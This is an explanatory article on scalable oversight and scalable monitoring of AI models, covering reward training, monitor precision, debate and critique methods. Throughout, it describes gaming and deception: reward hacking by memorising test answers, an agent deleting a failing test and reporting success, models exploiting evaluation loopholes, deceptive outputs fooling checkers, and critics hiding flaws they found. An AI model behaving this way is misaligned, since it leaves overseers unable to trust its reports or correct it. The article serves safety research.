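# Scalable supervision and scalable monitoring of large AI models

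## How large models are trained, deployed and checked

Scalable supervision and scalable monitoring are two research agendas in AI safety. Scalable supervision, which most papers call scalable oversight, develops methods that keep training signals accurate when a model's work is too hard or expensive for people to judge unaided. Scalable monitoring builds automated systems that check the activity of models in use, quickly and cheaply enough to handle its volume. Both start from how companies ordinarily build and run large models.

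### From pretraining to release

A large language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training changes these weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the usual stages in the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that grew out of the 2023 government summit at Bletchley Park.

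In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. With text, the task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been specifically trained to answer requests.

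In post-training, developers usually begin with worked examples of the behaviour they want, then switch to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a judge scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge may be a person, another model, a program or some combination. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. These tests have become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

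The developer then builds the model into a larger system, with filters that block harmful inputs or outputs and software that connects the model to other programs. Customers use it through a chat window or a programming interface, and the developer's own staff use it too, sometimes on a very large scale. Claude models write most of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. After release, developers continue to collect feedback and fine-tune, so a model in use may go back into training more than once.

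### How a score changes the weights

The reward is the score that training pushes a model to increase. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, then another, until the output is complete. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole output, written π(y | x) for output y and prompt x. The simplest form of the reinforcement-learning update is

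Δw ∝ (R − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here Δw is the change in the weights, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes that output more probable. The update therefore raises the probability of an output that scores above the baseline and lowers it for one that scores below.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem and two pass the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average score is 0.25. The update weights each attempt by its score minus this average, which is +0.75 for the two passes and −0.25 for the six failures. Small updates like this, repeated over many thousands of problems, change what the model does. The formula has no term for why an attempt scored well. If one of the passing programs contained a list of the expected test answers and computed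 nothing, the update strengthens that trick exactly as much as it strengthens code that solves the problem.

With human feedback, the reward begins as a comparison. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People are far too slow to do this for every output in a training run, so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

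P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Once the reward model predicts the collected comparisons well enough, it scores new outputs with nobody present. A modest amount of human labour can go a long way like this. For InstructGPT, an early series of models trained on human feedback, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) gave a cost of about 20,000 hours of feedback and less than 2% of the computing that had gone into pretraining GPT-3. People preferred the result to a pretrained model a hundred times larger.

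Automated graders score individual answers without a person. In mathematics and programming, a program can often compare a final answer with a known one, or run code against a set of tests. Formal proof systems such as Lean go further and can check every step of a mathematical argument by computer. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes such systems as a source of automatic feedback that can make up for scarce training data. People still use their judgement earlier, when they write the tests or state the theorem.

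In either case the model learns from a score that the developer can compute. Researchers call this the proxy reward, R, and distinguish it from the true reward, R*, the score that a fully informed judge would give. The program with the memorised test answers has a high R and a low R*.

### Agents and their records

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This takes extra computation each time someone uses the model, but it lets the model break a problem into steps. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress on hard problems to this reasoning.

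An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to repair a program that fails a test. The model writes a few lines of reasoning, calls a tool that opens a file, receives the contents, reasons again, edits a function and runs the tests. It may repeat this loop dozens of times before it reports that the repair is done. The trajectory is the full record of the run: instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. Someone who reads only the final report can miss important problems, such as an agent reporting a repair when its trajectory shows that it deleted the failing test.

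Reinforcement learning works in much the same way on trajectories as on single answers. The model is often scored only at the end, and the update then raises or lowers the probability of everything the model wrote along the way, including its reasoning. Deployed agents have so far done more programming than anything else. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls through Anthropic's public interface in an analysis covered by The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

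### Work that people cannot readily judge

Training on human feedback assumes that people can accurately evaluate a model's work. OpenAI called this a fundamental limitation in 2022 and expected the assumption to become less reliable as models improved and took on tasks that are harder to evaluate, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. It warned that models might then learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear.

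In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a research mathematics challenge that leading experts had set from their own fields. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 6 October, it published 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. The company had posed about 4,000 problems, and an average result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Mathematicians typically need months or years to accept a major result, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

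The first errors surfaced within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company had acknowledged that the results were at different stages of verification and that those without a Lean formalisation might contain errors. Only about 42% of the main results had a formalisation, according to the repository's count, reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors,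 possibly serious ones.

Specialists struggled to reach a verdict on the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty in number theory, his own field, and told New Scientist that acceptance would take time. Infobae reported that only one had a formal verification. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem.

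Formalising everything may yet become a remedy in mathematics, but it takes a lot of work. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of an AI-generated proof that ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. Even when a formal proof passes the check, people still have to establish whether it matches the written one. OpenAI published a Lean formalisation with its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the formalisation did not correspond to the accompanying paper, although Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem.

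Much of the field hopes that checking work is easier than producing it. In 2022 OpenAI expected this to hold for research on AI alignment, especially when the evaluators had AI assistance. A section of *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, is headed "Verification or Evaluation Is Not Always Easier Than Generation." The contrast between three hours of computing and months of refereeing is fairly good support for that claim, at least where people work unaided. Mathematics is also a favourable case for checking, because it has an exact standard of correctness and a machine that can apply it, while a plan for a research programme has neither.

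### Work that people cannot read in full

There can be too few readers even when each piece of work is easy to judge. This was part of the problem with the mathematics release. Its guide to the abstracts alone ran to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called just going through the list overwhelming.

In training, the shortage of human graders affects anyone who wants human scores on long outputs. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in June 2025 of long proofs in reinforcement learning, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." Tao also thought problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad were too hard for AI to solve in real time, but within weeks an OpenAI model had solved five of six. His point about graders still holds. Three former Olympiad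 winners could mark one model's answers to six problems, but a training run needs a score for every attempt.

Anthropic's engineers are able to review code, but The Decoder reported that human review has become the company's new bottleneck because the models write so much code.

Some invented numbers show what automation can do about this and what it costs. Suppose a company's agents produce 100,000 trajectories a day and a person needs ten minutes to read one. Reading them all would take more than 2,000 people a full working day. A monitor, meaning a system that scores a working model's activity so that someone or something can act on the score, can reduce the pile to a list of flagged cases. Suppose also that 100 of the trajectories contain the bad conduct the company is looking for, and that the monitor sorts them like this:

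| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad conduct | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the conduct occurs, here 0.1%. Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor catches, 90 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 90 out of 1,089, about 8%. Eleven flags in every twelve therefore point at harmless work, although the monitor looks good on both of the other measures. The general relation is

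precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

When the conduct is rare, the second term in the denominator dominates. If one trajectory in ten were bad, the same monitor would reach a precision of about 91%, so precision measured on a test set full of bad cases is a poor guide to precision in live use. At the original base rate, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision from 8% to about 47%.

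Even the poor list saves a lot of labour, since 23 people could read the 1,089 flagged trajectories in a day. The ten missed cases are harder to find. They are among the 98,911 trajectories that weren't flagged, and a reviewer who read a random thousand of those would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. A company can calculate precision by reading the trajectories it flagged, but to estimate recall for conduct this rare, it generally needs cases whose answer it already knows, such as misconduct that testers have planted.

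## What separates supervision from monitoring

A reward model that scores answers and a monitor that sorts trajectories both take in a record of what a model did and return a score. A developer could use the same network for either job, but researchers treat them as parts of two different problems, and the names for those problems have changed considerably in ten years.

### How the terms developed

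Later papers usually trace the term "scalable oversight" to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which lists five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The abstract calls this one "scalable supervision", but the section on it is titled "Scalable Oversight". The problem is how to train a system when judging its work properly takes too long to do often. In the paper's example, the designer of an office-cleaning robot would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, so it is also rewarded for sweeping a mess under the rug.

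The user in this story can tell whether an office is clean, but she lacks the time to check. The main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but researchers evaluate it on all of them. To do well, the agent has to learn which easy-to-obtain signals predict the real reward, and when. In one version, it can also request the reward for the attempts that would teach it most. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with a very simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts, to see whether the agent would learn nearly as fast as with full information.

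"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) has no section on monitoring, but it suggests forms of it in two places. One suggestion is to leave a few deliberate weaknesses in the environment as trip wires, watch them, and stop the agent immediately if it exploits one. The other is to have people check risky actions before a learning agent tries them. The paper warns that these checks also face the scalable oversight problem, since the agent may take too many actions, or act too fast, for people to keep up. It thus already used "scalable oversight" to cover more than training scores.

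*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made monitoring one of four main problems, alongside robustness, alignment and the safety of the wider systems around a model. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its four authors, had also worked on the 2016 paper. This paper's comparison was with nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose operators depend on warnings. A detector needs high recall and few false alarms, since people who get too many alarms stop responding to them. When it finds something, it can switch the system to a safe fallback and pass the case to a person. The paper also classed as monitoring some work that has little to do with watching a model in use, such as producing well-calibrated probabilities, so that people know when to overrule a model, and searching for hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the weights.

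A year later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. They described supervision as labels, reward signals or critiques, so training was still central, but the limit was now human ability rather than human time. They also applied the term beyond training, to any technique that lets people reliably "use or train" a model more capable than themselves. Later writers have read this focus on human ability back into the older paper by Amodei and colleagues. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, credits Amodei and colleagues with asking how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed those of their evaluators.

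The term "scalable oversight" is still used inconsistently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines it by limited resources and bandwidth, which is close to the 2016 sense. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), it means accurate training supervision for tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *AI Alignment* (2023) cites both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, does much the same, citing limits of expertise, cost or time. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes scalable oversight as the problem that designers have limited resources to monitor an AI's actions, which makes it hard to distinguish from monitoring.

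"Oversight" without "scalable" is a looser term still. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), another AISI publication, defines it as the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties. That covers audits before release, monitoring during training or use, and investigations after an incident. The paper notes that this is weaker than scalable oversight, which concerns whether the techniques could be robust enough to train superhuman systems. A check used in training has to keep working while the model changes in whatever direction the check rewards, whereas a check used to detect a fault only has to work on the model as it currently is.

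*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses oversight in a more legal sense, in which people can watch agents in real time and override them where necessary. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), a talk about the work of the research organisation Transluce, Sarah Schwettmann described the classic question as whether training makes systems match human judgements or perform tasks accurately. Schwettmann extended oversight to measuring how close deployed systems are to failure. In Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), "scalable monitoring" means using large amounts of computing to build better monitors for coding agents.

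### Two ways to draw the line

It is more useful to ask what people do with a check than what they call it. The obvious distinction is by time, with supervision during training and monitoring in production. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this in presenting Google DeepMind's plan for models that might knowingly act against their developer's intent. In training, "amplified oversight" uses AI to help a human judge, with the goal of a signal as good as the judge could give with a full understanding of the model's reasons and unlimited time to reflect. If training fails, monitoring and access controls limit the damage when the model runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also separates methods for development from tools for control after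 deployment. Its categories overlap slightly, since research on verifying AI overseers matters at both stages but appears under control and monitoring.

The other line depends on what the verdict does. If it changes the model's weights, the check is supervision. If it triggers an action, such as an alert, a block or a human review, the check is monitoring. The two criteria agree on the most familiar cases and disagree on others:

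| Case | Sorted by time | Sorted by use of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A reward model scores answers during training | Supervision | Supervision |
| A classifier blocks a deployed agent's command | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| A monitor watches a training run and alerts staff, who keep its scores out of the reward | Supervision | Monitoring |
| Staff fine-tune a released model on conversations that a monitor flagged in production | Monitoring | Supervision |

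Shah and colleagues think it is useful to monitor a system during training, but add that developers may want to keep the monitor out of the training signal, because the system could learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of dropping it. Separating supervision from monitoring by when they happen puts the monitor and the reward in the same category, which loses the distinction this advice depends on. The trip wires of 2016 raise the same problem, since they stop an agent that is still learning.

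A monitor scores conversations in production, but when developers use its flags to select or label fine-tuning data, the flags affect the model's weights as a reward would. This isn't rare, because developers often put released models back into training.

How the verdict is used is therefore the better criterion. It separates checks that training pushes the model to satisfy from checks that it doesn't, which affects how far a passing score can be trusted later. Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter on Steinhardt's *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* approved of using Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing collections of agent transcripts, to find faults in training environments and then fix them. No flag enters the reward there, but the tool's findings still affect the weights. A developer who trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest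 flags has also let a monitor's verdict shape the product. These cases differ from training on the verdict in degree, because a repaired environment reflects one finding that a person has considered first, while a reward gives training a score for every attempt.

The criterion classifies uses of a tool, so the same tool can serve both supervision and monitoring. Shah and colleagues recommend that a cheap monitor check everything and send the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable, expensive ones, including monitors built with amplified oversight. Having two copies of a model criticise each other's work in front of a judge could provide a reward in training and a reason to block a command in production.

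### The two agendas compared

| | Scalable supervision | Scalable monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the verdict | Changes the model's weights | Triggers an alert, a block, a shutdown or a human review |
| Meaning of "scalable" | Judgements stay accurate as the work outgrows unaided judges | Cost and speed keep up with the volume of activity |
| Base rate of bad cases | Often high, since many training attempts fail | Usually very low for serious misconduct |
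| Latency | Minutes or longer can be acceptable, though late scores slow training | Seconds or less to block an action; hours or days for later review |
| Cost of passing a bad case | Training makes similar cases more common | That case does its harm |
| Cost of rejecting a good case | Training makes good work of that kind less common | Interrupted work, wasted reviewer time and, eventually, ignored alarms |
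| Source of ground truth | Experts or known answers, kept from the judge during the experiment | Planted misconduct, confirmed incidents and tasks with checkable sabotage |
| Does the watched model adapt to the check? | Yes, at every update | Not through its weights, unless verdicts return to training |

Because the base rates differ, good performance in one role is weak evidence of good performance in the other. A judge used in training often chooses between two answers, or sorts attempts when a large share of them fail, so being right 95% of the time makes it quite useful. A monitor looks for rare events, so with the same error rate, most of its alarms would be false. However, a monitor doesn't need to rank good work. It can ignore the difference between an adequate repair of a program and an excellent one, while a judge that ignores this difference gives training no signal for improving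 on adequate repairs.

How much delay is acceptable in monitoring depends on the intended response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which monitors and then human reviewers go through transcripts of a company's internal agents. Nobody has to decide while the agent waits, but the agent may already have done damage by the time anyone notices a problem.

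Supervision and monitoring also use different substitutes for ground truth when testing their methods, and each has a weakness. For supervision, Bowman and colleagues proposed experiments on tasks that experts can judge but the participants can't. The experts stand in for a fully informed judge and mark only the final result, but it is uncertain whether a method that works below expert level will also work above it. For monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues suggested implanting hidden behaviour in models to see whether detectors find it, and Apollo Research injects failures into real trajectories of coding agents. These labels are reliable because the testers know what they planted, but real misconduct may not look like the planted kind.

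Adaptation may be the most important row, and "no" would be too simple an entry for monitoring. Apollo hopes to improve its monitors over many rounds of simulated attack while deployed models get no matching chance to adapt. This advantage lasts only while developers keep the monitors' verdicts out of training. Even then, if a monitor blocks an agent's command, the agent can try another route within the same run, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected malicious users to use machine learning to evade detection. But finding a way around one block doesn't change every later copy of the model, as a training update does.

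Keeping the verdicts out of training has a drawback as well as a benefit. The commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that a model learns less about its overseer if developers use the overseer only for audits, and would probably have a harder time deceiving it. But the same commenter felt that an oversight method adds less value if nobody can train on it.

The agendas also differ in how much they are used in practice. GovAI describes offline monitoring as something frontier companies already do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. According to Steinhardt, however, chat assistants already provide simpler help by doing some of the labelling in ordinary training with human feedback.

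### The same errors in two uses

An invented example shows why it matters how a checker's verdict is used. Suppose a checker reviews a set of outputs, of which 48% are good, and it approves 95% of the good ones. Another 50% are ordinary bad outputs, and it approves 5% of those. The remaining 2% are bad outputs with a feature that always leads the checker to approve them, such as a confident reference to a test that nobody ran.

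As a monitor that blocks whatever it does not approve, this checker lets through

50% × 5% + 2% × 100% = 4.5%

of all traffic as bad outputs. It catches 91% of the bad cases and blocks 5% of the good ones. If the mix of outputs is the same tomorrow, these figures will be the same too.

Now suppose the developer trains on the verdicts. In the simplest version, each round multiplies the share of every type by its approval rate and then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%:

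new share = old share × approval rate of that type / overall approval rate

This is roughly what happens when a developer keeps the approved outputs and trains the next version of the model to imitate them. The results look like this:

| Rounds of training | Good | Ordinary bad | Always-approved bad | Overall approval rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 48.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 50.1% |
| 1 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 90.7% |
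| 3 | 95.4% | under 0.1% | 4.6% | 95.2% |
| 10 | 93.5% | about 0% | 6.5% | 95.3% |
| 30 | 83.7% | about 0% | 16.3% | 95.8% |
| 62 | 49.9% | about 0% | 50.1% | 97.5% |
| 100 | 12.4% | about 0% | 87.6% | 99.4% |

The always-approved type starts at one twenty-fourth of the good type, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1/0.95 each round. The two are equal when (1/0.95)ⁿ = 24, so n = ln 24 / ln(1/0.95), or about 62 rounds.

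Within three rounds, the share of good outputs doubles. Blocking could not achieve this, because a monitor would keep throwing away half of what the model produced. *Safetywashing* (2024) lists, among the intuitive arguments it calls dubious, the argument that anomaly detectors and monitoring can handle many of the failures scalable oversight is meant to address. The doubling is one answer to that argument, since detectors and monitors can stop some of those failures from reaching anyone but can't teach the model to do the work.

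After the third round, the good share falls steadily while the approval rate keeps rising. A developer who watched only the approval rate would conclude that the model had improved in every round.

A small change in the checker's approval rate can matter little for monitoring but a lot for training. If the checker approved the deceptive 2% only nine times in ten, the bad outputs that the monitor passes would fall only from 4.5% to 4.3% of traffic. In training, those deceptive outputs would now score below the good ones and gradually disappear. A monitor's performance depends on its total errors, weighted by harm, whereas the result of long training depends on whether any kind of bad output scores higher than good work. Rarity also gives little protection in training. At the original approval rate, a deceptive type that began at one output in a million would still catch up with the good type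 after about 255 rounds, which is only about four times as long as it would take from a starting share 20,000 times larger.

Some of the model's many omissions make it too pessimistic. Developers usually penalise an AI model for moving far from its starting point, which can slow or stop the deceptive type from taking over. They also run separate tests, repair a checker when they find a hole in it, and stop training when quality drops. Training can also improve the good outputs. If the checker rejects one in twenty of them for awkward formatting, training will fix the formatting and remove the deceptive type's advantage.

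Other omissions have the opposite effect. The example fixes the three types, but real training can produce tricks that were not in the first batch. It also assumes that lessons about one type don't carry over to another, though they can in a neural network. A round does not correspond to any set amount of real training, so the number 62 can't be used to predict anything about an actual run. For monitoring, the example assumes steady traffic, but users who discover what gets past the monitor may send more of it.

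### Quality per hour of human time

The table above gives "scalable" two meanings, one about difficulty and one about volume. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people who discuss scalable oversight overemphasize difficulty. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, he accepts that the techniques might help with actions too subtle for any human to understand. But he considers them more central for overseeing an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person could eventually judge, given more time than the developer can spare. A good technique then gives better judgements for the same amount of human time, or equally good ones for less.

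The key quantity is the time available to review each action. Suppose a project has 100 reviewers who work eight hours a day and must judge 48,000 actions a day. Each action gets one minute, so a flaw that takes half an hour to find will get through, even though every reviewer could find it with enough time. If an AI assistant can point reviewers to the suspicious lines and cut that half hour to a minute, the team can catch such flaws in every action without becoming more skilled.

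Developers might also need fewer judgements. Shlegeris suggests that larger models may learn more from each label, in which case it could be better to produce far fewer labels and put much more effort into each. The same 800 hours would cover 160 five-hour judgements. He calls for careful research on this trade-off, because it determines how subtle a flaw the process can catch.

Shlegeris brings supervision and monitoring closer together by defining scalable oversight as the assessment of actions that an AI has taken or proposed, whether to train the model or to find out if the actions would be catastrophic. In the discussion below the post, one participant gives the example of an agent that submits a change to a codebase. A reviewer has to rate how good the change is and also decide whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it adds a security hole. The same reading would support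 both the rating, which could be used in training, and the decision, which could stop the change. Shlegeris also separates low throughput (too few judgements for the budget) from high latency (judgements that arrive too late). High latency is a problem for both uses, since agents have to wait for reviews and continuous training works less well with late labels.

Recent experience gives this account some support. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts can no longer understand it. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026 also fit the account fairly well, since specialists mostly needed time.

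The reply is that people can't judge some work, however much time they spend on it. Shlegeris concedes that an action can be so subtle that overseeing it would take more than the project's whole budget, and that it then makes no difference whether people could judge it with more money or couldn't judge it at all. He doubts that this describes the first models capable of transforming the economy or doing serious damage, because he doesn't expect them to be much smarter than people. A commenter who agreed with the quantitative account pointed to a harder obstacle, obfuscated arguments, which more reading time may not help with. These are long chains of reasoning in which every step looks plausible but there is an error that neither the judge nor an honest AI assistant can find.

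How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer affects how well a developer can measure the errors of its quick checks. If time is the only obstacle, the developer can take a small random sample of cases, spend days on each, and count how often the quick check was wrong. That doesn't work for cases people can't judge however long they spend, so there the developer has to trust a method because it worked on easier problems.

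## How AI helps humans supervise training

Most methods of scalable supervision depend on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. An AI model searches for flaws, and a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, checks what it found. The methods differ mainly in how they stop the first model from misleading the checker.

### Critiques

The simplest kind of helper reads a question and a model's answer, then writes a critique, a short description of a flaw. A labeller checks the critique and scores the answer with it in mind. Training then uses the score as usual.

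Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). In one example, a model asked for the setting of a story described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Labellers who saw such critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers who worked alone. The critiques also helped labellers find the planted flaw 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. Larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise.

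OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) applied the idea to code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises both projects as showing that critiques help people find flaws, but that critics also report problems that don't exist. A labeller who believes a false critique marks down good work, and checking every critique carefully uses up some of the time the critic was supposed to save.

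A critic model can also leave out a flaw it has detected. Saunders and colleagues trained the same model to write answers, rate whether an answer had a flaw, and describe the flaw. They found no clear trend of the gap between rating and describing flaws narrowing as models grew, which suggests that even large models can detect flaws they don't describe. Showing the labeller the rating would only partly help, because the rating alone doesn't identify a specific flaw to check.

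### Recursive reward modelling

As the work gets harder, people may no longer be able to judge the critiques either. In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed training the helpers in the same way as the model they help to judge. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, people train a model on their feedback with the help of a critique assistant, and they train the assistant the same way.

Suppose the task is to write a plan for a medical trial. One AI helper summarises earlier trials, another checks the statistics, and a third estimates the cost. People can judge each smaller job, so they can train a reward model for each helper. They then use the three reports to compare whole plans, and train another reward model on those comparisons. The resulting planner can help them judge something larger, such as a research programme. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of increasingly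 capable reward models that help train increasingly powerful systems.

The method's weak point is that each level relies on the ones below it. If labellers gave higher scores to tidy literature summaries, the first helper may have learned to omit awkward findings, and people who use its summaries to compare plans will miss them too. The method also assumes that the work divides into parts that are easier to judge than the whole, but a trial plan can have sound statistics and a reasonable budget and still be designed to answer a pointless question.

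In 2022, Bowman and colleagues were still hoping for empirical trials of recursive reward modelling and debate. Debate has since had a good many.

### Debate

Another way to keep a helper honest is to reward an opponent for exposing its dishonesty. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. Two copies of a model take opposite sides of a question and argue in turns. A judge reads the transcript and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as possible at every equilibrium of the game (every point where neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone).

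The judge can settle a debate without following the whole argument. Suppose one debater defends the result of a 1,024-step calculation, which is far too long for the judge to check. The opponent asks for the value at step 512. If the opponent disputes that value, the supposed error is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. After ten such rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

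*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains a result from complexity theory about which answers debate can certify. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ), debate can certify answers to exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems are thought to go far beyond what the judge could solve alone. But the result assumes that the debaters already play perfectly. The same paper argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, because a winning strategy only helps if training can find it.

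Obfuscated arguments are a more specific threat, because the halving procedure works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. If an argument has a thousand plausible steps and one is faulty, a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the early provably correct protocols covered only limited classes of problems, so it was still doubtful that debate could break down highly complex ones.

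In prover-estimator debate (2025), the prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each of them a probability instead of having to name the false one. This works for problems that are sufficiently stable, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems, with a stronger guarantee based on strategies that are best for a debater whatever the opponent does. It takes empirical work to find out how many practical questions are stable enough.

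### Learning from weak or easy labels

Critiques, recursive reward modelling and debate all try to improve the judge's verdicts. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI instead asked in 2023 how much a strong model could learn from imperfect labels. In their method, weak-to-strong training, a small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels examples. The developer fine-tunes a much stronger pretrained model on those labels, then compares the stronger model's answers with the correct ones.

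A student model can do better than the teacher that labels its training data because it may already have learned the right concept in pretraining, so the labels only need to show it which concept to use. It does worse when it learns the teacher's mistakes. A strong student can learn the pattern in systematic mistakes, so these are more dangerous than random mistakes, which have no pattern to learn and do limited damage.

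In easy-to-hard training, people label only the problems they can judge and hope the model will generalize to problems they can't. The labels are correct, but the model might learn from them to give either correct answers or answers that a person would find correct, since these are the same on every easy example.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − weak teacher's accuracy)

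The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 60%. PGR is zero if the student only matches its teacher and 100% if it reaches the ceiling.

A related approach uses a process reward model, which gives more labels for each piece of work by scoring every intermediate step instead of only the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the evidence for this approach comes mainly from mathematics and code. In mathematics, the evidence favours process reward models when each step has an answer that somebody can verify, but open-ended work by agents often lacks such steps.

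### Measuring progress without a better judge

Researchers need correct labels to calculate PGR, but a developer who had correct labels for the real task would train on them. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the general problem, which is that oversight methods are hard to verify because they are meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

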